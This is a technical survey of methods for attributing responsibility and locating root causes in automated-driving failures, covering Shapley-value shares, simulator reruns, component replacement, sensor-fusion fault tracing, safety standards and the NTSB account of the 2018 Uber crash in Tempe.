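When several vehicles are moving, an investigator may want to know how much each driver contributed to a collision. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Who is Responsible?*, answer with Shapley values calculated from counterfactual reruns. For each moment t of the recorded drive and each group S of road users, they calculate

r(t, S) = the lowest achievable probability of a collision if the members of S act as safely as possible at moment t, the others do what they actually did at that moment, and everyone drives as safely as possible afterwards.

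The method adds up r over all the moments, computes each road user's Shapley value, and rescales the values to sum to 1. The paper calls the result a "degree of responsibility", but it is a share, unlike Chockler and Halpern's measure. Under that measure, each of the six voters in the majority in the 6–5 election has a degree of 1, whereas equal shares would be 1/6.

Niu and colleagues simulated three types of crash from a catalog published by NHTSA.

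| Crash | Shares |
|---|---|
| A car hits a pedestrian while another car drives alongside | Striking car 1, other car 0 |
| A car making a U-turn collides with a motorcycle, with another vehicle nearby | Car 1/2, motorcycle 1/2, other vehicle 0 |
| A vehicle leaving a gas station merges into a truck | Merging vehicle 1, truck 0 |

In the U-turn crash, the car and the motorcycle would get equal shares whether either could have avoided the collision alone by stopping or both had to act, so the equal split does not show who could have prevented it. Niu and colleagues write that the two needed to cooperate, but then describe how either could have avoided the collision while the other did what it actually did. The shares also don't account for right of way, and Niu and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller measure would include laws and conventions.

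The truck's share is zero because the model only lets it continue in its lane. If the truck could have braked in time, it might have received some of the responsibility. The simulations also divide the road into cells as long as a vehicle, and a vehicle that stops stays in its cell, although a real car on a dry road needs about 12 meters to stop from 50 km/h.

Since everyone in these simulations drives perfectly after moment t, a mistake counts only if it makes the collision unavoidable. Every simulated maneuver also succeeds, so the shares depend entirely on the last moment at which the road users could still have avoided the collision. A driver who had been speeding for ten seconds would get no responsibility for speeding if everyone could still have avoided the collision until someone else turned across the road.

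Newer work varies what receives a share of the outcome and what alternative it is compared with. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also uses Shapley values, and in one example assigns more responsibility to an agent with a 0.8 chance of being able to stop than to one with a 0.4 chance. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) divides an outcome among moments in time. It removes a moment's contribution by replacing the action taken then with the action of a default policy, so the shares depend on whether the default is, for instance, to brake or to keep going.

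Researchers can also start from a safe drive and find out what kept it safe. *CounterScene* (2026) identifies the vehicle that yielded in a recorded scene, removes its safety margin and uses a generative model to continue the scene. In one recording, a vehicle on a side road waits for the recording car to pass. In the altered version, the vehicle pulls out and the two collide. This suggests that the recorded drive was safe because the other driver yielded, if the generated traffic behaves like real traffic.

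### Letting a language model choose the reruns

A busy scene allows far more reruns than anyone could examine, and most of them are irrelevant. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to choose which ones to run. The system, AXIS, starts from a question such as "Why did vehicle 0 change lanes left?" The model can instruct the simulator to add or remove a vehicle, to make a vehicle perform a different maneuver at a certain time, or to report what a vehicle was doing. It writes an explanation after each rerun, for up to ten rounds.

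One model's explanation of the lane change cited two reruns. Vehicle 0 stayed in its lane when vehicle 1 did not merge and when vehicle 1 was absent. These reruns support the claim that vehicle 1's merge was a but-for cause of the lane change in the simulator.

Gyevnár and colleagues tested five language models on ten driving scenarios and had another language model grade the explanations from 1 to 5. All five models had higher average correctness scores with AXIS than without the simulator, by 0.23 to 0.64 points. But the comparison favors AXIS because the researchers used the explanation from the round that the grader scored highest for each question, while the models without the simulator had only one attempt. Choosing the best of several attempts would raise the average even if the reruns provided no useful information.

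The researchers also checked whether an explanation helped the grader predict what a vehicle would do. Accuracy in predicting the vehicle's destination rose for four models and stayed the same for the fifth, while accuracy in predicting its next action rose for two and fell for three. The percentages imply about 22 questions per model, so a typical gain of 0.14 is three more correct answers. People have not yet graded the explanations, but Gyevnár and colleagues plan a study in which people will do so.

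### What the answer depends on

A rerun is informative only if the simulator reproduces the original crash when nothing has changed. In the earlier braking example, the car hit an obstacle 20 meters away on a road with a friction coefficient of 0.4. In a simulator with the coefficient set to 0.7, the car would stop in 14 meters and avoid the crash. An error that appears only in the altered scene is harder to notice. For example, a simulator might reproduce the recorded path correctly but miscalculate the car's grip on the new path it takes when an obstacle is removed.

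The crash also has to recur reliably. Elimelech and colleagues assume that nothing varies between runs except the scene. If a controller crashed in only 70% of identical runs, removing an irrelevant obstacle would appear to prevent the crash 30% of the time, and a single such run would give that obstacle a responsibility of 1. Ten runs of each version would usually show whether the obstacle affects the crash, since the chance of ten crash-free runs in a row would be about 6 in a million if it made no difference.

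*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes a system for auditing teams of robots. To repeat a run exactly, the system must fix the model weights, software versions and random seeds. It must also run the replays one at a time, because processing several together can change the order of additions and therefore the rounding. Where exact repetition is impossible, Audita repeats each replay and reports a confidence interval for how much the risk fell. To deal with preemption, it excludes commands whose effects never reached the outcome before running any replay. This requires a record of what each command did, which the obstacle model does not have.

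When a scene includes moving traffic, the rerun also depends on an assumption about how other road users would have reacted to the change. If an engineer deletes a car that was holding up a truck, the truck would probably have driven faster, but replaying its recorded path would make it slow down for a car that is no longer there. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* keeps the recorded action as long as the rerun matches the recording and draws a new action from the agent's policy once it doesn't. AXIS uses planning algorithms to control the other vehicles, while Niu and colleagues assume that everyone drives as safely as possible. These rules can lead to different answers about the same crash, and the recording alone cannot show which is right because it contains only what the drivers did in the original situation.

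Finally, whoever reruns the drive has to decide what it means for a cause to be absent. An obstacle can be removed, but the natural alternative to a pedestrian in the road may be a pedestrian waiting at the curb. This is similar to choosing a baseline for SHAP. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) illustrates the effect of such a choice with two voters, one controlling 8 votes and the other 3, who both support the winner. The second voter has a responsibility of 1/2 if the first could have split the 8 votes equally, but none if the first had to cast all 8 for the same candidate. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, argues that such judgments require a theory of what normally happens in addition to the equations of a causal model.

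The obstacle studies never vary the shape of the track or the controller, so both are unstated parts of every explanation. If a competent driver would have steered between obstacles 3, 5 and 6, the fault lies in the car, but a method that can only add or remove obstacles will still return a list of obstacles. To find the fault, engineers have to replace a component of the software and rerun the drive.

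## Tracing a fault through the components of the vehicle

Engineers can find a faulty component by rerunning a failed drive in a simulator with parts of the software replaced by perfect substitutes. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (Wan, Huai and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that does this for Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving stack. The tool starts from a simulated drive in which the car violated a rule, for instance by hitting something, speeding or never reaching its destination.

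The simulator can provide most of the substitutes because it controls the scene. The substitute for perception outputs the true position, size and velocity of every object. The substitute for prediction outputs the paths that other road users will follow in the scenario, and the substitute for localization outputs the car's true position. The substitute for control moves the car exactly along the planned trajectory. Planning has no substitute, because no known planner is certain to find the best trajectory in the time available.

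If an engineer replaces every component except one with perfect versions and the violation still occurs, this implicates the remaining component. The tool uses this test only for planning. If the violation disappears, the planner evidently avoids it when its information is correct and the car follows its plans. The tool then returns to the original software and replaces perception, prediction, control and localization one at a time. It reports the first component whose replacement prevents the violation.

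The result depends on the order of these replacements. In the earlier example, perception placed a pedestrian two meters from their true position, and prediction extrapolated from the wrong spot. Replacing prediction alone would also prevent the collision, because its substitute takes the pedestrian's path from the scenario instead of from perception's output. The tool correctly identifies perception as the faulty component because it tests perception first.

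In *Demo*, Wan, Huai and colleagues illustrate the test for planning with a car that stops permanently because of two obstacles beside the road. The car remained stuck after they replaced everything except planning. They then compared the code that ran during this failure with the code that ran when planning succeeded, which narrowed the search from about 400,000 lines to 53. Those lines included the check for whether the car had room to pass, which used a fixed safety margin.

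The tool also looks for when the error occurred. For planning, it reports the first planned trajectory that violates a rule. For other components, it uses a binary search to find the last output at which it could have started correcting the component's outputs and still prevented the violation. Repeated runs are never identical, so the tool matches outputs between runs by the car's position, speed and acceleration.

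Wan and colleagues tested the tool on eight real bugs and 39 faults they inserted. It identified the right component every time and the right output in all but one case, an inserted control fault. The real bugs are weak evidence for the tool's accuracy, because always answering "planning" would have been right for seven of the eight. The inserted faults are a better test, since only 11 of them were in planning. The analysis took up to 4 minutes for the real planning bugs and 17 minutes for the perception bug.

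However, perfect substitutes can lead to unfair blame. The substitute for prediction is given the actual future, so its forecast would include a pedestrian who suddenly turns and runs into the road. If this prevents the collision, the tool may attribute the collision to prediction, even though no real system could have predicted the turn. The tool can also attribute a collision to planning when no planner could have avoided it, such as when someone steps out five meters ahead of a fast car. Choosing a substitute is like choosing a baseline, and a good but realistic component would often be a more useful comparison than a perfect one.

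### When two components fail

The tool assumes that only one component caused the violation. Wan and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that some automated cars drive 18,000 miles between disengagements (when a human has to take over). If faults are independent, the chance of two in the same mile is below 1 in 324 million. But faults often share a cause, as when heavy rain degrades both the camera and the lidar. A fault can also stay hidden until another exposes it, as with the dead emergency brake in the earlier example.

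The following table applies the tool's procedure to pairs of faults.

| Faulty components | Violation with everything but planning replaced? | Violation with one component replaced? | Component named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception and localization, either enough | No | Yes, whichever is replaced | None |
| Perception and control, both needed | No | No, once perception is replaced | Perception |
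| Perception and planning, either enough | Yes | Not tested | Planning |
| Perception and planning, both needed | No | No, once perception is replaced | Perception |

If the tool identifies no component, the engineer knows that something is missing. The other answers look complete, although each omits a fault. Because only four components can be replaced, engineers could avoid this problem by running all 16 combinations of original and substitute components. These runs would show which replacements prevent the violation and whether planning can cause it by itself.

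### Tracing a fault through sensor fusion

Perception contains many modules, and replacing all of them at once does not show which one failed. In the 2025 paper *Interventional Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception Systems*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues introduced IRCA, a method for finding the causes of failures within perception. They developed it mainly on Autoware, another open-source driving stack. In one Autoware setup, one neural network detects objects in the lidar data, another detects objects in the camera images, and a separate module groups nearby lidar points into clusters. Later modules estimate shapes, filter out doubtful detections, merge the results and track the objects over time.

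IRCA works as follows:

1. Rerun the failed drive and compare each module's output with the true objects. Four indicators record whether the module missed an object, reported a "ghost" that does not exist, gave an object the wrong class, or got its position, size or motion wrong.
2. Build a causal graph of the modules with abnormal outputs. The arrows come from the software's configuration, which specifies where each module sends its output.
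3. Where branches of the graph merge, correct the output of the module with the fewest modules before it and rerun the system. If the merged result is now correct, keep that branch and discard the others. If not, discard that branch, mark the merging module as faulty and continue with the others.
4. Split the remaining chain in half, correct the outputs of the earlier half and rerun. If the failure persists, search the later half for faults. Then search the earlier half, using its own final output to judge whether a correction worked.
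5. Return the path of faulty modules, with the type of fault in each.

The interventions are necessary because a module that receives bad input can produce bad output without being faulty. If every detector misses a pedestrian, the tracker will miss them too, but repairing the tracker would not help.

In one real case, Autoware failed to detect a truck because both of its detection branches failed. On one branch, the lidar network missed the truck. On the other, the clustering module grouped the truck's points incorrectly, and the shape module then rejected the truck because the maximum size for trucks was too low. Repairing either branch would have been enough for Autoware to detect it. Each branch's set of faults is a necessary explanation in the sense used for obstacles, meaning a minimal set whose removal prevents the failure.

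Wang and colleagues write that they have not found any failures that required several faults to combine. Their own cases seem to contradict this, since the system missed the truck only because both branches had failed. IRCA can still find a repair, but it may discard the other faulty branch in step 3. The engineer would then not learn that the other detector had also missed the truck.

Ghost objects can cause a different problem. Suppose two detectors report the same ghost, and the merging module accepts anything either one reports. Correcting one detector leaves the ghost in the merged result. IRCA would then discard that detector's branch and identify the merging module as the cause, even though the module worked as designed.

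### How well IRCA finds the faulty modules

Wang and colleagues tested IRCA on seven groups of real faults that developers had reported, all of which made Autoware miss objects. They also created 12 groups of 100 scenes by inserting one or two faults, including ghost objects, wrong classes and wrong positions. They measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of named modules that are faulty) and recall (the share of faulty modules that the method names).

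The evaluation compared IRCA with AID, RCD, and the tool by Wan and colleagues. AID combines statistical debugging with interventions and assumes a single root cause. RCD normally learns a causal graph from data, but here it received the same graph as IRCA.

| Method | Real faults | One inserted fault | Two inserted faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRCA | 95.4% | 96.7% | 88.6% |
| AID | 75.0% | 94.2% | 63.6% |
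| Wan and colleagues' tool | 67.2% | 91.2% | 57.3% |
| RCD | 47.2% | 87.1% | 59.6% |

All four methods did well with one fault. With two faults, a method that names only one module can reach at most 50% recall and an F1 score of 67%. Two of the competing methods came close to this limit, so IRCA's main advantage is that it keeps searching after it finds a fault.

The 95.4% score comes from comparing IRCA's answer with whichever correct path it matches best. Averaged over all the correct paths, its score was 65.4% in the camera-and-lidar scenes and 45.0% in the scenes with two lidar branches. These figures are almost exactly two thirds and one half of its best-match scores for the same scenes, which suggests that IRCA usually found two of three faulty branches in the camera-and-lidar scenes and one of two in the lidar scenes. The 95.4% therefore reflects how well IRCA identified one workable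 repair, not how completely it described what had gone wrong. IRCA needed about three interventions and under five minutes per real failure.

IRCA also worked on a real car in two cases. In one, the car missed a pedestrian 13 meters ahead standing close to a parked car, and correcting the clustering module's output restored the detection. In the other, it missed a traffic cone 10 meters ahead. A person at the scene provided the true objects for comparison. In a smaller test on Apollo, IRCA identified the faulty modules in all ten scenes. For one missed pedestrian there, correcting the camera detector was not enough, because the fusion module discarded the detector's result.

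In another case, a simulated car stopped in front of an uphill ramp as if it were an obstacle, and IRCA ruled out the object-recognition modules. Further analysis showed that the planner was also receiving unfiltered lidar points, in which the slope looked like an obstacle. A graph that connected the lidar to the planner only through object recognition would have omitted the path that caused the failure.

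### Changing the scene and the software

Some methods need different evidence. *ACAV* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) automates causal analysis of accident recordings. According to Wang and colleagues, ACAV and the tool by Wan and colleagues are methods for finding the factors behind driving violations, but they work well only when the dependencies between modules are simple. IRCA needs correct outputs for individual perception modules, but it can return a path through several of them.

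*ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) looks for the root causes of accidents by changing both the physical scene and the driving software, an approach it calls "cyber-physical co-mutation". This requires an accident that can be reproduced with such changes. The paper gives the example of a Tesla that braked hard because its Autopilot recognized a stop sign on a roadside billboard. An investigator who could change only the scene would trace the braking to the billboard, while one who could change only the software would trace it to perception. Billboards are common and harmless, so engineers would presumably want to repair the software, but they also need to know about the billboard to reproduce the failure.

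### Testing a proposed cause in new scenes

A cause found in one drive may depend on details of that drive. If IRCA attributes a failure to the clustering module merging a pedestrian with a parked car, engineers can create similar scenes with other cars, pedestrians and weather, and run the original and repaired modules in each. If the diagnosis is right, the original module should often fail in the same way and the repaired one should not.

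*Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) automates the creation of such scenes. A language model generates a possible causal pattern from the evidence of a failed Autoware drive. For example, another road user might partly block the car's route, and the car might enter the conflict area without slowing enough. The model then generates new scenes that keep this pattern but change details such as the weather or the route. Fixed rules convert these scenes into simulator files. Two doctoral students judged whether the new failures had the same cause as the original.

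The researchers started with 30 failures and had each of six language models create one new scene per failure, which gave 180 scenes. As a control, the same models created another 180 scenes from only a summary of the original scene and the type of failure.

| Result | With causal pattern | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Some failure occurred | 94 | 87 |
| Same cause clearly preserved | 65 | 53 |
| Same cause clearly or partly preserved | 99 | 80 |

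The difference in clearly preserved causes could be due to chance (p = 0.104). When partly preserved causes are included, the difference is statistically significant (p = 0.011). But the test treated all 180 pairs of scenes as independent even though they came from only 30 failures, so the evidence is probably weaker than this p-value suggests.

A repeated collision does not confirm a diagnosis. Of the 94 scenes that produced a failure, 29 did not clearly preserve the original cause. In one example, the original failure was a collision with a road user in the car's path, but the control scene led to a red-light violation.

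*Bug2Scenario* tests only whether failures recur when the proposed cause is present. To support the diagnosis, engineers would also have to remove the cause from the new scenes and check that the failures stop. The proposed causes describe interactions on the road, so finding the faulty module would require a method such as component replacement.

### Attributing a failure to noise terms

Engineers can also look for components that behaved unusually given their inputs. Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues (2019), in *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers*, use a structural causal model in which each variable depends on its direct causes and a noise term:

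Xⱼ = fⱼ(direct causes of Xⱼ, Nⱼ).

The noise term Nⱼ represents everything else that affects the variable. If Nⱼ has an extreme value, something unusual happened at that point in the system. The method treats the noise terms as the players in a Shapley calculation.

Suppose a car is approaching a stopped vehicle. X₁ is the error in perception's estimate of the vehicle's position, X₂ is the error in prediction's estimate, and X₃ is the error in the planned stopping point. All are in meters, and each component adds its own error to the one it receives:

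X₁ = N₁, X₂ = X₁ + N₂, X₃ = X₂ + N₃.

The noise terms are independent and average zero. On one drive they are (5, 0, 0). Perception places the vehicle 5 meters too far away, and the other components pass on the error without adding to it. All three variables equal 5, and the car plans to stop 5 meters too late.

Now suppose an engineer trains a model to predict the stopping error X₃ from X₁ and X₂. The best predictor is f(X₁, X₂) = X₂, because X₁ provides no further information once X₂ is known. With marginal SHAP, the value function is

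v(none) = 0, v(X₁) = 0, v(X₂) = 5, v(both) = 5.

SHAP therefore gives all 5 meters to X₂. This describes the predictor correctly, but X₂ is only a symptom of perception's error.

To attribute the stopping error to the noise terms, we substitute the equations into each other and get X₃ = N₁ + N₂ + N₃. The value of a set of noise terms is the sum of their observed values, because the terms outside the set average zero. N₁ gets all 5 meters, and the other two get zero. The next table compares this drive with two others in which a different component makes the error.

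| Noise (N₁, N₂, N₃) | Variables (X₁, X₂, X₃) | SHAP scores (X₁, X₂) | Noise scores (N₁, N₂, N₃) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0, 0) | (5, 5, 5) | (0, 5) | (5, 0, 0) |
| (0, 5, 0) | (0, 5, 5) | (0, 5) | (0, 5, 0) |
| (0, 0, 5) | (0, 0, 5) | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 5) |

SHAP gives the same scores whether the error is in perception or prediction. When the error is in planning, the model predicts zero, so SHAP has nothing to divide among the features, even though the car stops in the wrong place.

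Both calculations use the same Shapley formula, but their results differ because they use different players and value functions. Changing only the value function is not enough here, since conditional SHAP would attribute 2.5 meters each to X₁ and X₂ on the first drive. Asymmetric Shapley values, which add causes before their effects, would attribute all 5 meters to X₁. They work in this chain because they attribute to X₂ only what it adds to X₁, which is exactly N₂. Finding a root cause requires separating a component's own error from the error it inherited, which the Shapley formula does not do by itself.

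### Attributing how unusual an outcome is

The method by Janzing and colleagues divides up a measure of how unusual the outcome was instead of its size in meters. Their outlier score is

S(x) = −log P(g(X) ≥ g(x)),

where g measures how extreme a value is, for example by its distance from the average. If each noise term in the chain follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 meter, a stopping error of at least 5 meters in either direction occurs about once in 257 drives. The score is the natural logarithm of 257, or 5.55.

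The Shapley values are then about 8.78 for N₁ and −1.62 each for N₂ and N₃. The last two are negative because the zero errors in prediction and planning made such an extreme outcome less likely, not because these components corrected the perception error.

An engineer could have found the cause here without Shapley values, since a noise term of 5 is extreme and the other two are zero. In their experiments, Janzing and colleagues tested this simpler approach rather than the Shapley calculation. In 190 randomly generated causal graphs, it identified disturbed variables better than a method that looked for extreme values without considering their causes.

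They also applied it to a station just downstream of where three English rivers meet. On 16 March 2019, the flow there was 9.58 standard deviations from its average, but only 2.39 standard deviations from what the model predicted given the flows upstream. Most of the unusual flow had therefore come from upstream.

The Shapley calculation is more useful when several noise terms are unusual and affect the outcome to different degrees. For example, it would attribute no part of a late stop to a large error in the seat-heater temperature, because that error has no effect on stopping.

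### Learning the graph from data

The chain assumes that the engineer knows the causal graph. *Causal-discovery-based root-cause analysis* (Yokoyama, Shingaki and colleagues, 2024) estimates it from data instead. Like Causal SHAP, its method, CD-RCA, uses independence tests to remove connections. It also uses the order of events in time to help determine the direction of the arrows. It then fits an equation to each variable, calculates the noise terms and attributes a model's prediction error to them.

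The researchers tested CD-RCA on simulated data in which X₁ influenced X₂, and X₂ influenced the variable that a model was predicting. They added a large error to X₁ in 50 cases. CD-RCA gave X₁ the highest score, while LIME, a version of integrated gradients and three other methods almost never did. Most of these methods attributed the error to X₂, as SHAP does in the braking example.

CD-RCA used 10,000 observations of a system with only a few variables, so the graph was easier to learn than it would be for a whole car. CD-RCA also found that its method could miss the root cause if the disturbance was small compared with the average noise, or if the disturbed variable did not affect the variable the model predicted. A wrongly estimated graph can cause further errors. In the pilot on a vision-language-action model, for instance, the fitted causal model missed some disturbances that had a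 measurable effect.

### What these methods require

Engineers can take much of the part of the graph that describes communication between software components from the system's configuration. They still need to include unexpected connections, such as the one that sent unfiltered lidar points to the planner. They also have to account for feedback, because the car's motion changes what its sensors record next. They usually do this by giving each variable a separate copy for each time step. Twenty signals recorded ten times a second for ten seconds then become 2,000 variables, which is far too many to compute exact Shapley values.

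Weilbach, Gerwinn and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual-based Root Cause Analysis for Dynamical Systems*, reduce computation by restoring one part of the system to normal at one moment and checking whether the failure disappears. This ignores interactions, so it can miss the causes of a failure when either of two faults is enough to produce it. They can also replace the equation that determines how a part responds to its inputs, which matters when, for example, a component starts doubling every error it receives. They found more root causes this way than by changing only the noise terms.

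An engineer must also be able to recover the noise terms from the records. In the chain, N₂ is X₂ − X₁. But if a detector reports only "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian", many different noise values could have produced the same output. When the detector misses a pedestrian, the engineer cannot tell from that output how close it came to detecting them.

Hidden common causes are another difficulty. If fog disturbs both the camera and the lidar but is not in the model, their noise terms will vary together, which violates the method's assumption that they are independent. The engineer might then identify two separate root causes when the real one was the fog.

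A fault can also lie in the connection between two components. Perception might detect a pedestrian correctly, but its message might reach the planner too late. A model with noise only in the components has no separate term for this delay, so *Root Cause Explanation of Outliers under Noisy Mechanisms* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2024) adds a noise term to each connection. It uses integrated gradients instead of Shapley values, so computation grows in proportion to the number of components and connections. *Score-based Integrated Gradient for Root Cause Explanations of Outliers* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) presents a related method that handles more complex equations and does not need the original training data to explain a new failure, though it still requires the causal graph.

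All these methods need detailed records. Wan and colleagues note that driving software can produce more than 100 messages a second, and that a single planning message can contain over a thousand numbers. Component replacement and IRCA also need the correct outputs for comparison. A simulator provides these automatically, but after a real crash someone may have to reconstruct the position of every relevant object from the recordings.

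End-to-end models are harder to analyze because they often have no clear boundaries between components. Even when a model has recognizable perception and planning stages, these may exchange lists of numbers whose correct values are unknown. An engineer can look up an object's true position in a simulator, but not the 256 numbers that a perfect perception stage in UniAD would have sent.

Engineers can still replace the parts whose meaning they know, such as the camera images, the speed input or the final trajectory. The braking experiment on Alpamayo 1.5 corrected the trajectory in this way, but it did not identify which of the network's internal calculations had failed.

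## What safety standards and official investigations require

Before a company puts an automated car on the road, its engineers write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. After a crash, government investigators have to support their findings. A ranking of a model's inputs provides only a small part of what either group needs.

### From triggering condition to hazardous behavior

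Priyadershi and colleagues compare explanation methods with four documents that guide such safety cases. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, meaning hazards from equipment that malfunctions, such as a camera that stops sending images. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the design is inadequate for the situation, such as when a working camera cannot pick out a pedestrian against a low sun. Engineers who follow it also search for hazardous situations they don't yet know about. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds requirements for AI components and their training data. AMLAS, guidance from the University of York, divides the assurance of a machine-learning component into six stages.

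ISO/PAS 8800 describes how an AI component can lead to harm as a chain:

triggering condition → fault or functional insufficiency → AI error → hazardous behavior.

In the camera example, the low sun is the triggering condition. The functional insufficiency might be that developers trained the detector on too few images taken into the sun. The AI error is the missed pedestrian. Prediction and planning then treat the road as empty, and the car does not brake. The failure requires both the sun and the insufficiency, since a better-trained detector would have detected the pedestrian despite the sun, and this detector works well at noon. Developers can therefore prevent the failure either by adding such images to the training data or by not letting the car drive into a low sun.

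The standard requires engineers to identify the errors, faults and insufficiencies in this chain. It suggests techniques such as counterfactual analysis and causal Bayesian networks, which are probability models built on a directed graph. A SHAP score could support one link in the chain by showing that glare in the image lowered the detector's confidence. It would not reveal the gap in the training data or show whether a more cautious planner would have slowed down anyway.

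### Scoring explanation methods against the standards

Priyadershi and colleagues turned the four documents into 19 criteria across seven stages of a system's life: hazard identification, safety requirements, data management, model development, verification, runtime monitoring and incident investigation. The four criteria for incident investigation require that a method's output can locate the fault, distinguish a root cause from a symptom, classify the trigger as known or unknown, and support an update of the safety case.

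The researchers then judged whether the output of each of six classes of method could satisfy each criterion, however well engineers applied the method. They count two of the classes, structural causal models and causal tracing, as causal and the other four as non-causal.

| Method | Satisfies | Partly satisfies | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal models | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing | 9 | 7 | 3 |
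| Counterfactual explanations | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Written reasoning of a VLA | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Grad-CAM (heat maps from a network's gradients) | 2 | 3 | 14 |

A method earns two points for each criterion it satisfies and one for each it partly satisfies. For each stage, the researchers calculate

gap = (best causal score − best non-causal score) / maximum possible score,

and they conclude that the stage requires a causal method if the gap is at least 30%. At hazard identification, structural causal models score 8 out of 8 and the best non-causal method scores 3, so the gap is 62.5%. The gap is 50% at both data management and incident investigation. At the other four stages, the causal methods have no lead.

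SHAP fails the criterion of locating the fault because it ranks features without identifying a root cause. The rubric allows SHAP at two stages, safety requirements and verification. It suits verification because engineers at that stage want to know how the trained model behaves. For example, they might check whether a braking network relies on the seat-heater signal, then confirm the answer by changing that signal and rerunning the network.

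Priyadershi and colleagues assigned the scores themselves and checked that no single one-step change, such as from "fails" to "partly satisfies", would alter their conclusions. This is a mild test, because a second rater could easily disagree about several scores. For incident investigation, raising the best non-causal method by just two steps would reduce the gap to 25%, below the threshold. The researchers plan to have outside raters score the methods without seeing the original scores, and they promise to downgrade any conclusion that the raters contest.

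The result also depends on how one reads the standards. Priyadershi and colleagues take "causal" in Pearl's interventional sense and acknowledge that other readings would favor causal methods less. A safety engineer, for example, might take a cause-and-effect chain to mean a well-reasoned account of how a failure develops. The criterion about root causes and symptoms is also the paper's formalization of what the clauses imply, but the conclusion about incident investigation does not depend on it. Without that criterion, structural causal models would score 6 out of 6 and no non-causal method could score more than 4, so the gap would still be at least 33%.

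A larger problem is that the six classes of methods leave out simulator reruns and the replacement of software components, both of which can help to locate a fault. The rubric therefore gives a good reason not to rely on a SHAP ranking alone after an incident, but it does not show that investigators need a structural causal model. Few researchers seem to use one for this purpose. Priyadershi and colleagues report finding no such models at any stage of development in either of the two surveys of explainable driving systems they consulted.

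The rubric also covers only the type of output, so a causal graph with every arrow reversed would still meet the criterion for a directed chain. The fitted causal model in the researchers' own pilot missed real effects.

### Testing a suspected cause before any incident

Engineers identify hazards before there is a failed drive to rerun. Koopmann and colleagues propose stating each suspected cause at this stage as a causal model that engineers can test. They begin with what they call a criticality phenomenon, a factor that tends to accompany dangerous situations. Their main example is low friction between tires and road. Criticality is roughly the combined risk to everyone in a traffic situation.

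Testing the model requires a measure of criticality, such as the brake threat number, which is the deceleration a situation requires divided by the deceleration the car can achieve. If the number is above 1, the car cannot stop in time. In the earlier example of a car traveling at 50 km/h with an obstacle 20 meters ahead, stopping in time requires 4.8 m/s². With a friction coefficient of 0.7, the car can brake at 6.9 m/s², and the threat number is 0.70. With a coefficient of 0.4, it can brake at only 3.9 m/s², and the number rises to 1.23.

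The engineers draw a graph of how low friction arises and what it affects, for example from rain and freezing temperatures to ice, from ice to friction, and from friction to the threat number. They then use it to answer four questions:

1. Does the model explain when and why low friction occurs?
2. How much does low friction, set by intervention, change criticality?
3. Does low friction explain the criticality that they measure?
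4. How much would a proposed safety rule reduce criticality?

The engineers use the second question to rule out factors that merely accompany danger, such as running wipers. If the effect is large enough, they look for variables they can control. One possible rule is that the car does not operate when precipitation is at least 10 mm per hour and the temperature is 0°C or lower.

Koopmann and colleagues contrast this with a rule that cars always stay at least 5 meters from other road users. That rule would also lower the average threat number, but it would not help a car skidding on an empty icy road, and it would make cars keep an unnecessary distance from parked vehicles.

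Using fleet records to determine whether a rule works is harder than the fourth question suggests. A rule that keeps cars parked in freezing rain removes those drives from the records, and they may also have been darker than average. The fleet's average criticality could then fall by more than the change in friction would explain. Engineers can separate the two effects in a simulator by changing the friction while keeping the light constant.

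A model of this kind covers only the causes someone thought to include. Friction and weather are obvious candidates, but an unsuitable rule in the prediction software would appear in the graph only if an engineer had already suspected it.

### How investigators explained a fatal crash

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent US agency that investigates accidents and determines their probable causes. It does not assign fault or liability, and the law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) covers a March 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber test car with a human operator at the wheel struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night.

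Investigators used the car's recorded data to reconstruct what the software had concluded about her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
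| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane |

The car detected the pedestrian in time but did not predict that she would cross its path. Each time the software changed her classification, it discarded her previous positions, which showed that she was moving across the road. Its design also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. When the software finally recognized the danger, it suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because of concerns about false alarms. By then the car could not avoid her within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of a collision.

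The car reported no sensor or system failure, so the hazard falls under ISO 21448. The triggering condition was a person crossing away from a crosswalk with a bicycle, and the insufficiencies were in the software's design. An attribution method could have helped explain why the classifier's output kept changing. But the classifier's scores could not have revealed the rule that discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions, because that rule operated on the classifier's output.

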